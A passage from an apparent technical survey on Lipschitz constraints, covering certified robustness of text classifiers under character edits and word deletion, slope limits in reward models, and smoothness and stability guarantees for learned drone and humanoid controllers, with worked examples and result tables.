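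More recent results improve parts of this calculation. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the corrected softmax constant of 1/2 holds in every p-norm, which tightens some bounds for attention. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) bounds a transformer language model, but the bound is again a product over the layers. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

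### Why text is different

Pixels can change by any small amount, but the smallest possible change to a text is one character. Changing "not" to "now" turns "the film is not good" into "the film is now good", and a good classifier should then change its answer. A certificate that covers both sentences would guarantee that the classifier gives them the same answer, so it would be wrong about one of them.

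Word order matters too. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "the earth revolves around the sun" and "the sun revolves around the earth", which contain the same words but make opposite claims.

Distances between embeddings don't solve this problem. Words with opposite meanings may have similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts, while two wordings of the same request can be far apart. Inserting a word at the start of a sentence also shifts every later word, so a position-by-position comparison shows changes everywhere. According to *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), certificates for changes to embeddings typically cover no edits to the text.

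### Certificates for edits

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) built convolutional text classifiers that are 1-Lipschitz in character-level edit distance.

Inside the network, a text becomes a sequence of vectors. The distance between two sequences is the smallest total change that turns one into the other, where replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new vectors, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length. A convolution that reads ten characters at a time uses each character in ten windows, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of the norms of its ten weight matrices. Dividing every layer by its constant limits the change in the margin to at most 1 per edit. If the margin is 2.7, then no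 two edits can change the prediction.

The table shows their most accurate setting for each dataset. The exhaustive check runs the classifier on every text one edit away, and the last column gives accuracy under an attack that makes at most two edits.

| Dataset | Clean | Certified, 1 edit | Exhaustive check, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Under attack, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 38.8% | 62.1% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
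| SST-2 (film opinions) | 70.0% | 14.6% | 48.8% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Fake-News | 100% | 85.3% | 86.7% | 68.7% | 76.0% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 31.4% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 59.8% |

On AG-News, computing a certificate took about 0.01 seconds, while the exhaustive check took 29 seconds because a text can have more than 85,000 neighbours at distance 1. The Fake-News results come from only 50 texts.

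The SST-2 figures are weak. A classifier that gives every sentence the same answer is right on 55.7% of the validation data, and since no edit can change its answer, its certified accuracy is also 55.7%. Penalising the Lipschitz constant instead of fixing it at 1 either pushed the network towards giving every sentence the same answer or left almost no answers certified. Without any constraint, accuracy was 86% to 89% but certified accuracy was zero.

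Longer texts were easier to certify. On AG-News, the certified texts averaged 259 characters and the others averaged 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character usually matters less to the meaning of a longer text.

Their method doesn't cover transformers. Besides the problem with attention, changing one character can change several of a transformer's tokens.

### Deleting words at random

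Randomised smoothing avoids these obstacles because it works with any classifier. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a version that randomly deletes parts of the input and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on the shortened copies. *CERT-ED* (2024) extended it to text classification with more than two classes.

Suppose two texts differ in one token and the method deletes each token with probability 0.9. When it deletes the differing token, the remaining texts can be identical, and the classifier then gives the same answer for both. The vote share of any class therefore differs by at most 0.1 between the two texts. With r replaced tokens, the limit is 1 − 0.9^r. A winning class with 95% of the votes keeps at least 0.95 − (1 − 0.9⁵) = 54% after five replacements, which is still a majority. Similar calculations cover insertions and deletions.

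The base classifier has to work with nine tenths of the text missing, which is easier for a long article than for a short sentence. Huang and colleagues therefore made the deletion rate depend on the length of the text. Their method increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this corresponds to about five more replacements, because each one multiplies the number of covered texts by a million or more. Like other smoothing certificates, these are probabilistic, and they apply to classifiers, not to models that write long answers.

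### Noisy text and preference labels

Some variation in text isn't harmful label noise. If "she ordered a" continues with "coffee" 60% of the time and "tea" 40% of the time, the best prediction gives the words those probabilities, and a smooth function can do that. A model must be steep to memorise which word followed each of many slightly different contexts. The law of robustness covers such fits only for numerical inputs with a suitable distribution, so it doesn't give a minimum steepness for a language model.

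Jia and colleagues trained language models on scrambled text and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would make prediction equally hard. Larger Qwen2.5 models handled text scrambled by a fixed rule better than smaller ones did, but not randomly scrambled text, where the word order is real noise with no rule to learn. Between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, the increase in perplexity fell from 21.8% to 17.0% with the fixed rule and rose from 33.6% to 39.3% with random scrambling.

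They also injected noise into the models' layers. On shuffled text, the largest effect on perplexity fell from 0.03 to 0.004 as the models grew. This suggests that larger models are less sensitive to random noise, but it doesn't bound their response to a disturbance in the worst direction.

A reward model scores each answer, and it usually learns from preference labels, which record people's choices between two answers. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is A's score minus B's. To assign 99% probability to a recorded choice, the model needs a gap of 4.6 between the two scores. If the vectors for the two answers are 0.1 apart, that gap requires a slope of at least 46, whether the recorded choice was right or wrong.

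Limiting the slope to 10 would reduce the largest possible gap to 1 and the probability to 73%. That would weaken the effect of a mistaken choice between two nearly identical answers, but also the effect of a correct choice between two answers that differ only in the word "not".

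## Robots and drones with learned controllers

A limit on slope can stop a controller from doing its job. Take a system with a single state x, such as the tilt of a pole, which the controller should keep at 0. At each step the controller chooses an action u, and the next state is

x' = 1.2x + 0.1u.

Without any action, x grows by 20% per step. The policy u = −kx gives x' = (1.2 − 0.1k)x. The state shrinks only if 1.2 − 0.1k is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 2 and 22. With a smaller k, the correction is too weak, and with a larger k, each correction overshoots by more than the original error.

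No other policy that depends only on x can get around the lower limit. Suppose the policy has Lipschitz constant L and two copies of the system start a distance d apart. Their actions differ by at most Ld, so their next states are at least (1.2 − 0.1L)d apart. With L = 1, the distance grows by at least 10% per step, so the policy cannot bring both copies to 0. The distance also grows for every other L below 2, so any Lipschitz limit below 2 makes control impossible. A 1-Lipschitz network would need its output multiplied by more than 2 to control this system.

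With k = 5 and an irregularity of size at most h added to the policy, the next state satisfies |x'| ≤ 0.7|x| + 0.1h. Whenever |x| is above h/3, the 30% reduction is larger than the 0.1h that the irregularity can add, so |x| shrinks. In the long run the state stays within h/3 of the target, which is 0.01 for h = 0.03.

The slope of the irregularity doesn't appear in this calculation. The ripples 0.03 sin(x) and 0.03 sin(1000x) both keep the state within 0.01, although one has a slope of at most 0.03 and the other reaches 30. But if a sensor reading is off by 0.001, the −5x part of the policy changes the action by 0.005, and the slow ripple adds at most 0.00003 to this, while the fast one can add 0.029. On a robot, these rapid changes in the action appear as jitter. Whether the state stays bounded depends on the height of small-scale irregularities, while jitter also depends on their slope.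 Rounding steps are extremely steep but very low, so they barely affect this loop.

### Neural Lander

When a drone flies close to the ground, the air from its rotors increases its lift and can keep it from touching down. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict this force and used a limit on the network's slope to prove that the drone is stable. A conventional controller, not the network, calculates the force the drone needs to follow its planned path, subtracts the network's prediction, and converts the result into motor commands.

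A pilot collected the training data by flying a 1.47 kg drone by hand for just under six minutes, partly at heights between 5 cm and 1.5 m. The label at each moment was the drone's mass times its acceleration, minus the force of gravity and the expected thrust. The network had four hidden layers and took 12 inputs describing the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor commands. Spectral normalisation kept its Lipschitz constant below a chosen value.

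The proof combines the errors in velocity and position into one quantity,

s = velocity error + Λ · position error,

where Λ is a positive number (a matrix in the full version). If |s| stays below some value, the position error eventually stays below that value divided by Λ. The controller pushes against s with strength K. If the network's prediction were exact, s would shrink exponentially to zero. With a prediction error ε and a drone of mass m,

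m · (rate of change of s) = −Ks + ε.

As with the irregularity in the one-state example, the size of the prediction error limits s to about ε/K, and the error's slope doesn't matter.

The network's slope matters for a different reason. The predicted air force depends on the motor commands, but the controller needs the predicted force to choose those commands. It avoids this circle by putting the previous command into the network. If all the other inputs stay fixed, repeating the calculation settles on a consistent command as long as

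b · L_a < 1,

where L_a is the network's Lipschitz constant and b is the largest factor by which the conversion from forces to commands can stretch a change. For example, suppose the command must satisfy u = 10 − f(u). If f(u) = 0.5u, starting from 0 gives 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, which approach the solution of 6.67. If f(u) = 2u, the values are 10, −10 and 30, and they keep growing.

In flight the controller does this calculation only once per step, so its prediction is slightly out of date. The resulting error is at most L_a times the change in the command, and Shi and colleagues assume that this change is at most ρ|s| for some small number ρ. They then use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as a system approaches its target. Theirs is V = ½ms², and its rate of change is at most

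−(K − L_aρ)s² + ε_m|s|,

where ε_m is the largest prediction error. V falls whenever |s| is above ε_m/(K − L_aρ), so the position error eventually stays within

ε_m / (Λ(K − L_aρ)).

For illustration, let Λ = 2, K = 5 and ε_m = 0.2, with units based on metres, newtons and seconds. The limit is 2.5 cm when L_aρ = 1 and 10 cm when L_aρ = 4. The proof gives no limit when L_aρ = 5.

The most important assumption is that ε_m exists and is small for every state and command the drone may encounter. Shi and colleagues support it by noting that networks tend to predict well on inputs similar to their training data. Limiting the network's slope helps a little, because if the true force has Lipschitz constant L_f, the error at a distance r from a training point can exceed the error at that point by at most (L_a + L_f)r. But L_f is unknown, and six minutes of flight leave large gaps in a 12-dimensional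 space. The guarantee is useful only if the network is accurate, since a network that always predicts zero also satisfies the theorem, with ε_m equal to the largest force from the air.

Shi and colleagues assume more about motor commands than their argument supports. They argue that the motors respond much faster than the position controller, so successive commands soon differ by no more than a small fixed amount. The theorem requires this difference to shrink along with s. If the difference only stayed below a fixed amount c, the drone's error would still be bounded, but by (ε_m + L_a·c)/(ΛK).

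In take-off and landing tests by Shi and colleagues, the controller ended with a height error of 13 cm without the network and 0 with it. The network also reduced sideways drift by up to 90%. On an elliptical path that passed over the edge of a table, a network trained for that setting reduced the height error from 15.3 cm to 2.7 cm. A purely linear model reduced the error but couldn't land the drone. Without spectral normalisation, the network could produce unexpected outputs that led to a crash. Shi and colleagues don't say how many flights crashed for this reason.

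### Wind, slopes and close formations

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, extended the method to changing wind. They trained a network, again with spectral normalisation, on 12 minutes of flight in six steady winds. It learns patterns of air force that all the winds share, and during flight the controller adjusts how much each pattern contributes. The table gives the average distance from a figure-eight path, in centimetres:

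| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional feedback | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| Adaptive, without a network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The training winds reached only 6.1 m/s, so the last three columns show results in winds stronger than any the network was trained on. Much of the improvement over conventional feedback comes from adaptation alone, and the network reduces the remaining error by a fifth to a half.

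O'Connell and colleagues proved that the position error shrinks exponentially to within a limit. The limit is a weighted sum of the model's error, the measurement noise, the size of the adjustable coefficients and how fast the wind changes them. Noisier measurements therefore raise the limit directly, whereas Neural Lander's theorem has no separate term for measurement noise.

*Neural-ESO* removes the assumption that the network is accurate by adding an observer, a conventional estimator that infers the remaining disturbance from the drone's motion. The proof requires the true disturbance and the motor commands to change at limited rates, but it does not limit the network's prediction error. The network's slope still matters, because a steep network's prediction could change faster than the observer can track.

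With conventional feedback, the drone landed on flat ground with an average error of 10.95 cm. Adding a network in the style of Neural Lander reduced this to 2.49 cm, and adding the observer instead reduced it to 1.84 cm. The next table shows the error with both the network and the observer, for different limits on the network's Lipschitz constant. In the second test, a sloping surface near the landing spot changed the airflow.

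| Lipschitz limit | Error on flat ground | Error near the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 cm | 1.69 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.71 cm | 0.63 cm |
| 1.0 | 0.37 cm | 1.53 cm |
| 2.0 | 1.43 cm | 2.59 cm |

A limit of 0.2 left the network too flat to fit the aerodynamic force, while a limit of 2.0 made it too sensitive to noise and unfamiliar conditions. The best limit was lower near the slope, where the network's training was less relevant. The results are averages of a few landings, and the standard deviation was above 2 cm in five of the eight cases, so only the results with small spreads are reliable.

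Adding a network can increase the error even when the error stays bounded. In fast flight near the ground, the observer alone had an error of 1.91 cm, and adding the network trained on landings raised it to 4.09 cm. Retraining the network on 30 seconds of fast flight near the ground reduced the error to 0.89 cm.

Hsieh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight*, restrict the network's inputs instead of its slope. Their network predicts how the downdraught from one drone pushes another, using only the drones' positions and velocities. Because the motor commands aren't among its inputs, the controller can calculate the thrust directly, without the circular dependence in Neural Lander. They proved that this restriction preserves the mathematical structure needed for the direct calculation. With less than 30 seconds of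 training data, average tracking error fell by 31%, and two drones flew through a window with 10 cm between them. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) still limits slope, by penalising the spectral norms of a network that corrects a drone simulator.

### Humanoids that shake less

On a humanoid robot, the network is usually the policy. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions in a simulator and receiving a numerical reward. Simulated motors often respond instantly, so the policy can learn abrupt commands that real motors cannot follow.

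A common remedy is a gradient penalty, and researchers call the result a Lipschitz-constrained policy. The version in *DAMP* (2026) adds

average of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

to the training loss, where π(a|s) is the probability density of choosing action a in state s. During training the policy picks actions at random around a preferred action. If this randomness is Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation σ, the penalty equals the average of ‖J‖²_F/σ², where J is the Jacobian of the preferred action. It is therefore a Jacobian penalty whose strength depends on σ, and halving σ makes it four times as strong. Like other penalties on sampled slopes, it proves no limit on the slope elsewhere.

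Spectral normalisation gives a Lipschitz bound for the whole policy, provided the program doesn't underestimate the spectral norms. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) reports that the method performed about as well as gradient penalties in simulation and on a real humanoid, and used less memory during training. A bound on the policy doesn't prove that the robot will stay upright, because that also depends on how its body responds.

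*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of reducing jitter in a simulated humanoid. The action rate is how fast the commands change, in radians per second, and acceleration is in radians per second squared.

| Training method | Arms: action rate | Arms: acceleration | Legs and waist: action rate | Legs and waist: acceleration |
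|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic penalty on changing actions | 4.57 | 19.4 | 12.0 | 44.6 |
| Several smoothness rewards | 1.72 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 16.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 1.76 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 32.0 |

The gradient penalty made the arms about as smooth as the smoothness rewards did, but left the legs and waist much less smooth. Panchal and colleagues' method, DeCap, sets separate limits for each part of the body. It allows joint accelerations of up to 600 in the legs and waist, which must react to uneven ground, but only 20 in the arms. As a joint approaches its limit, the training episode becomes more likely to end early, and the policy then loses its future rewards. On the arms, DeCap achieved an action rate of 0.65 and an acceleration of 3.8. The limits are easier to interpret than a Lipschitz constant, but training only discourages the robot from exceeding them.

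Lowering the slope doesn't always make a robot gentler either. In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, the policy sets a target position for each joint, and a spring-like control law pulls the joint towards it. Suppose the spring has a stiffness of 100 and the target moves by J for each unit that the joint moves. The effective stiffness is then 100(1 − J). With J = 0.4, the stiffness falls to 60 and the joint gives way more easily. An ordinary slope penalty pushes J towards 0, which raises the stiffness back towards 100. The paper therefore penalises effective stiffness above a chosen limit. This penalty also applies only at sampled states, so it doesn't guarantee that the stiffness stays within the limit.

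### Repairing a smoothing penalty

Another kind of penalty compares the policy's actions in a state with its actions in nearby states. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, examined why one such method, L2C2, often had little effect. L2C2 picks random states around the current one, within a box whose size depends on how far the robot moves in one step. It then divides the difference between the policies at the two states by the distance between the states. They found three faults:

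- **Distance.** L2C2 used the largest change in any coordinate, as a share of the box size. With 50 coordinates this share averages 0.98, so nearly every sample counted as distant and received almost the lowest weight. The new version rescales the distance.
- **Difference between policies.** L2C2 used the Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1 and barely changes once two policies are far apart. For two Gaussian policies with standard deviation 1 and means 10 apart, the squared Hellinger distance has a slope of about 0.00001. The replacement, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has a slope of 10, so training can still pull the policies together.
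- **Averaging.** L2C2 averaged over all samples, so it didn't flatten the steepest places enough. The new version gives the worst samples more weight.

The revised penalty produced smoother motion in three benchmark tasks. On a real quadruped, it reduced energy use and helped the robot cope with sudden changes in target speed. These improvements are experimental results, and the method provides no proof that the quadruped is stable.

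*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* chooses neighbouring states from those the robot can reach from the same previous state, instead of creating them artificially. It proves that these states lie within a limited distance of each other if the random disturbances are bounded. This justifies the choice of neighbours but doesn't show that the robot is stable. In a simulated hopping task, fine-tuning with this method lowered a jitter score from 0.857 to 0.712, while the average reward rose slightly, from 3,330 to 3,478.

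Penalising changes in the action over time can make fast movements hard to learn. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), a large penalty of this kind slowed training and prevented a simulated character from learning a backflip. A policy that is linear in the state at each moment, trained with a Jacobian penalty instead, learned every task fastest.

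### Smooth models for planning

Some robots plan their actions with a learned model of how their bodies move. The planner predicts the outcome of a series of actions, then uses the model's gradients to improve those actions. When a foot hits the ground, its speed changes almost instantly, so an accurate model is very steep there and its gradients are a poor guide for the planner.

In *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, Moore, Lee and Chen (2026) deliberately made the model smoother than the physics it models. Each layer has a learned limit on its steepness, and training penalises the product of these limits only when it exceeds a budget. An earlier method calculated each limit from a parameter, using a formula that made the penalty pull almost ten times as hard on the parameter for a limit of 0.1 as on the parameter for a limit of 10. Small limits could therefore collapse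 towards zero and stop the network from learning. Moore and colleagues changed the formula so that the penalty pulls equally on every layer's parameter.

On a four-legged robot, the smoother models typically reduced the total penalty that the planner is designed to minimise over a movement by 10% to 50%. They also succeeded in all five attempts at tasks where ordinary networks failed every time. The product of the limits is a proven but loose bound on the model's steepness, and it doesn't guarantee anything about the robot's motion.

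### Noise in sensor readings and demonstrations

The one-state example shows how sensor noise interacts with slope. If each reading can be wrong by up to n, the policy u = −k · reading eventually keeps the state within

0.1kn / (1 − |1.2 − 0.1k|).

This is 3n for k = 3, 1.2n for k = 12 and 10n for k = 20. A policy that is barely steep enough to control the system tolerates noise less well than a moderately steep one.

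In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured how sensor noise affects behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions. They penalised the network when its Lipschitz bound exceeded a set limit, then disturbed its readings by up to 0.03, or 0.1 for CartPole. The table shows average rewards in four simulated tasks. Rewards aren't comparable between tasks.

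| Task | Lipschitz limit | No noise | Random noise | Worst noise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | none | 3,340 | 2,087 | 889 |
| | 50 | 3,330 | 2,647 | 1,094 |
| Walker2D | none | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 |
| | 30 | 4,370 | 4,368 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | none | 5,399 | 5,244 | 2,348 |
| | 5 | 5,313 | 5,313 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | none | 483 | 480 | 186 |
| | 10 | 473 | 474 | 207 |

As with image classifiers, random noise did little harm in most tasks, but noise in a chosen direction did a lot. The limit raised the average reward under the worst noise in every task, and barely lowered it when the readings were exact. However, results varied widely between runs, and the average reward of 2,268 for Walker2D has a standard deviation of 1,689.

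They also proved that noise of size ε reduces the reward by at most α · L · ε, where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant and α depends on the task. This limit is very loose. If future rewards lose 1% of their value per step, the largest reward is 1, and the task's own Lipschitz constants are 1, then α is 10,000. With L = 5 and ε = 0.03, the theorem allows a loss of 1,500, although the total reward can never exceed 100. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities of the next state change gradually with the action. This assumption can fail in a simulator without randomness, because two slightly different actions can lead to two different states, which the proof's measure treats as completely different.

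Wu and colleagues switched off the random variation in the expert's actions before recording them, so the demonstrations in these experiments were clean. The one-state example suggests what noisy demonstrations could do. Suppose the expert uses u = −5x, the recorded states are 0.01 apart, and the recorded actions are alternately 0.3 too high and 0.3 too low. A policy that fits them all has a slope of up to 65 and keeps the state only within 0.1 of the target. With a Lipschitz limit of 8, the policy can fall at most 0.03 further than the expert's between neighbouring states, so the ripple shrinks to about 0.015 on either side of the expert's policy and the state stays within 0.005 of the target. The limit works because it lies between the slope of 2 that control requires and the much steeper slope needed to fit the noise. It would help less if neighbouring demonstrations all had the same error.

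The labels for learned models of air forces are noisy too, because they depend on acceleration. At 50 readings per second, a 1 mm error in a position reading changes the simplest estimate of acceleration by 5 m/s², about half the acceleration due to gravity. O'Connell and colleagues use a more accurate formula but still treat the labels as noisy. In their flight tests, the average error was 7.5 cm outdoors, with satellite positioning and wind of up to 4.9 m/s, compared with 3.7 cm indoors in wind of 4.2 m/s. The difference suggests that poorer position readings make flight less accurate, though the changeable outdoor wind may explain part of it.

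On legged robots, impacts with the ground occasionally cause very large prediction errors. Under squared error, an error of 10 influences training ten times as much as an error of 1. Moore and colleagues used a loss based on the Cauchy distribution, which can give the larger error only a fifth of the smaller one's influence. This improved training and control.

### Checking a trained controller

The Lyapunov proofs for Neural Lander and *Neural-ESO* were derived by hand and rely on assumptions about the network. Another approach is to train a controller first, then use a program to check that a Lyapunov function decreases under that controller.

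In the one-state example, the distance |x| can serve as the Lyapunov function. Suppose the policy is a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 8. The program calculates the decrease |x| − |x'| at points 0.015 apart, from −1 to −0.1 and from 0.1 to 1, and finds that it is at least 0.03 at every point. Moving x by δ changes |x| by at most δ and x' by at most (1.2 + 0.8)δ, so the decrease changes by at most 3δ. Every state in these ranges is within 0.0075 of a checked point, so the decrease is at least 0.03 − 3 × 0.0075 = 0.0075 throughout them. About 120 calculations therefore prove that every state between −1 and 1 moves to within 0.1 of the target.

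The proof doesn't cover starting states outside this region. It also doesn't show that the state converges to exactly 0, because the decrease near the target is too small to verify with this grid. With several state variables, the program must also find a region that the system cannot leave, which may be much smaller than the region it checked.

The number of calculations grows very quickly with the number of state variables. A drone has 12, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation, so a grid with 120 points along each axis would have about 10^25 points. Steeper networks need finer grids. Raising the Lipschitz constant in the example from 8 to 80 requires points 3.4 times closer together, which in 12 dimensions multiplies their number by more than two million. Shi and colleagues mention the amount of computation as a drawback of an earlier method with a stability proof.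 Programs can reduce it by using a coarser grid where the decrease is large, or by checking each linear piece of a ReLU network separately, but large networks can have too many pieces to check.

Neural Lander's proof works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's Lipschitz constant, but it has to assume a limit on the prediction error. A program that checks the trained controller works without that assumption, but it needs equations for the drone's motion, including the air forces near the ground that Neural Lander had to learn from data.
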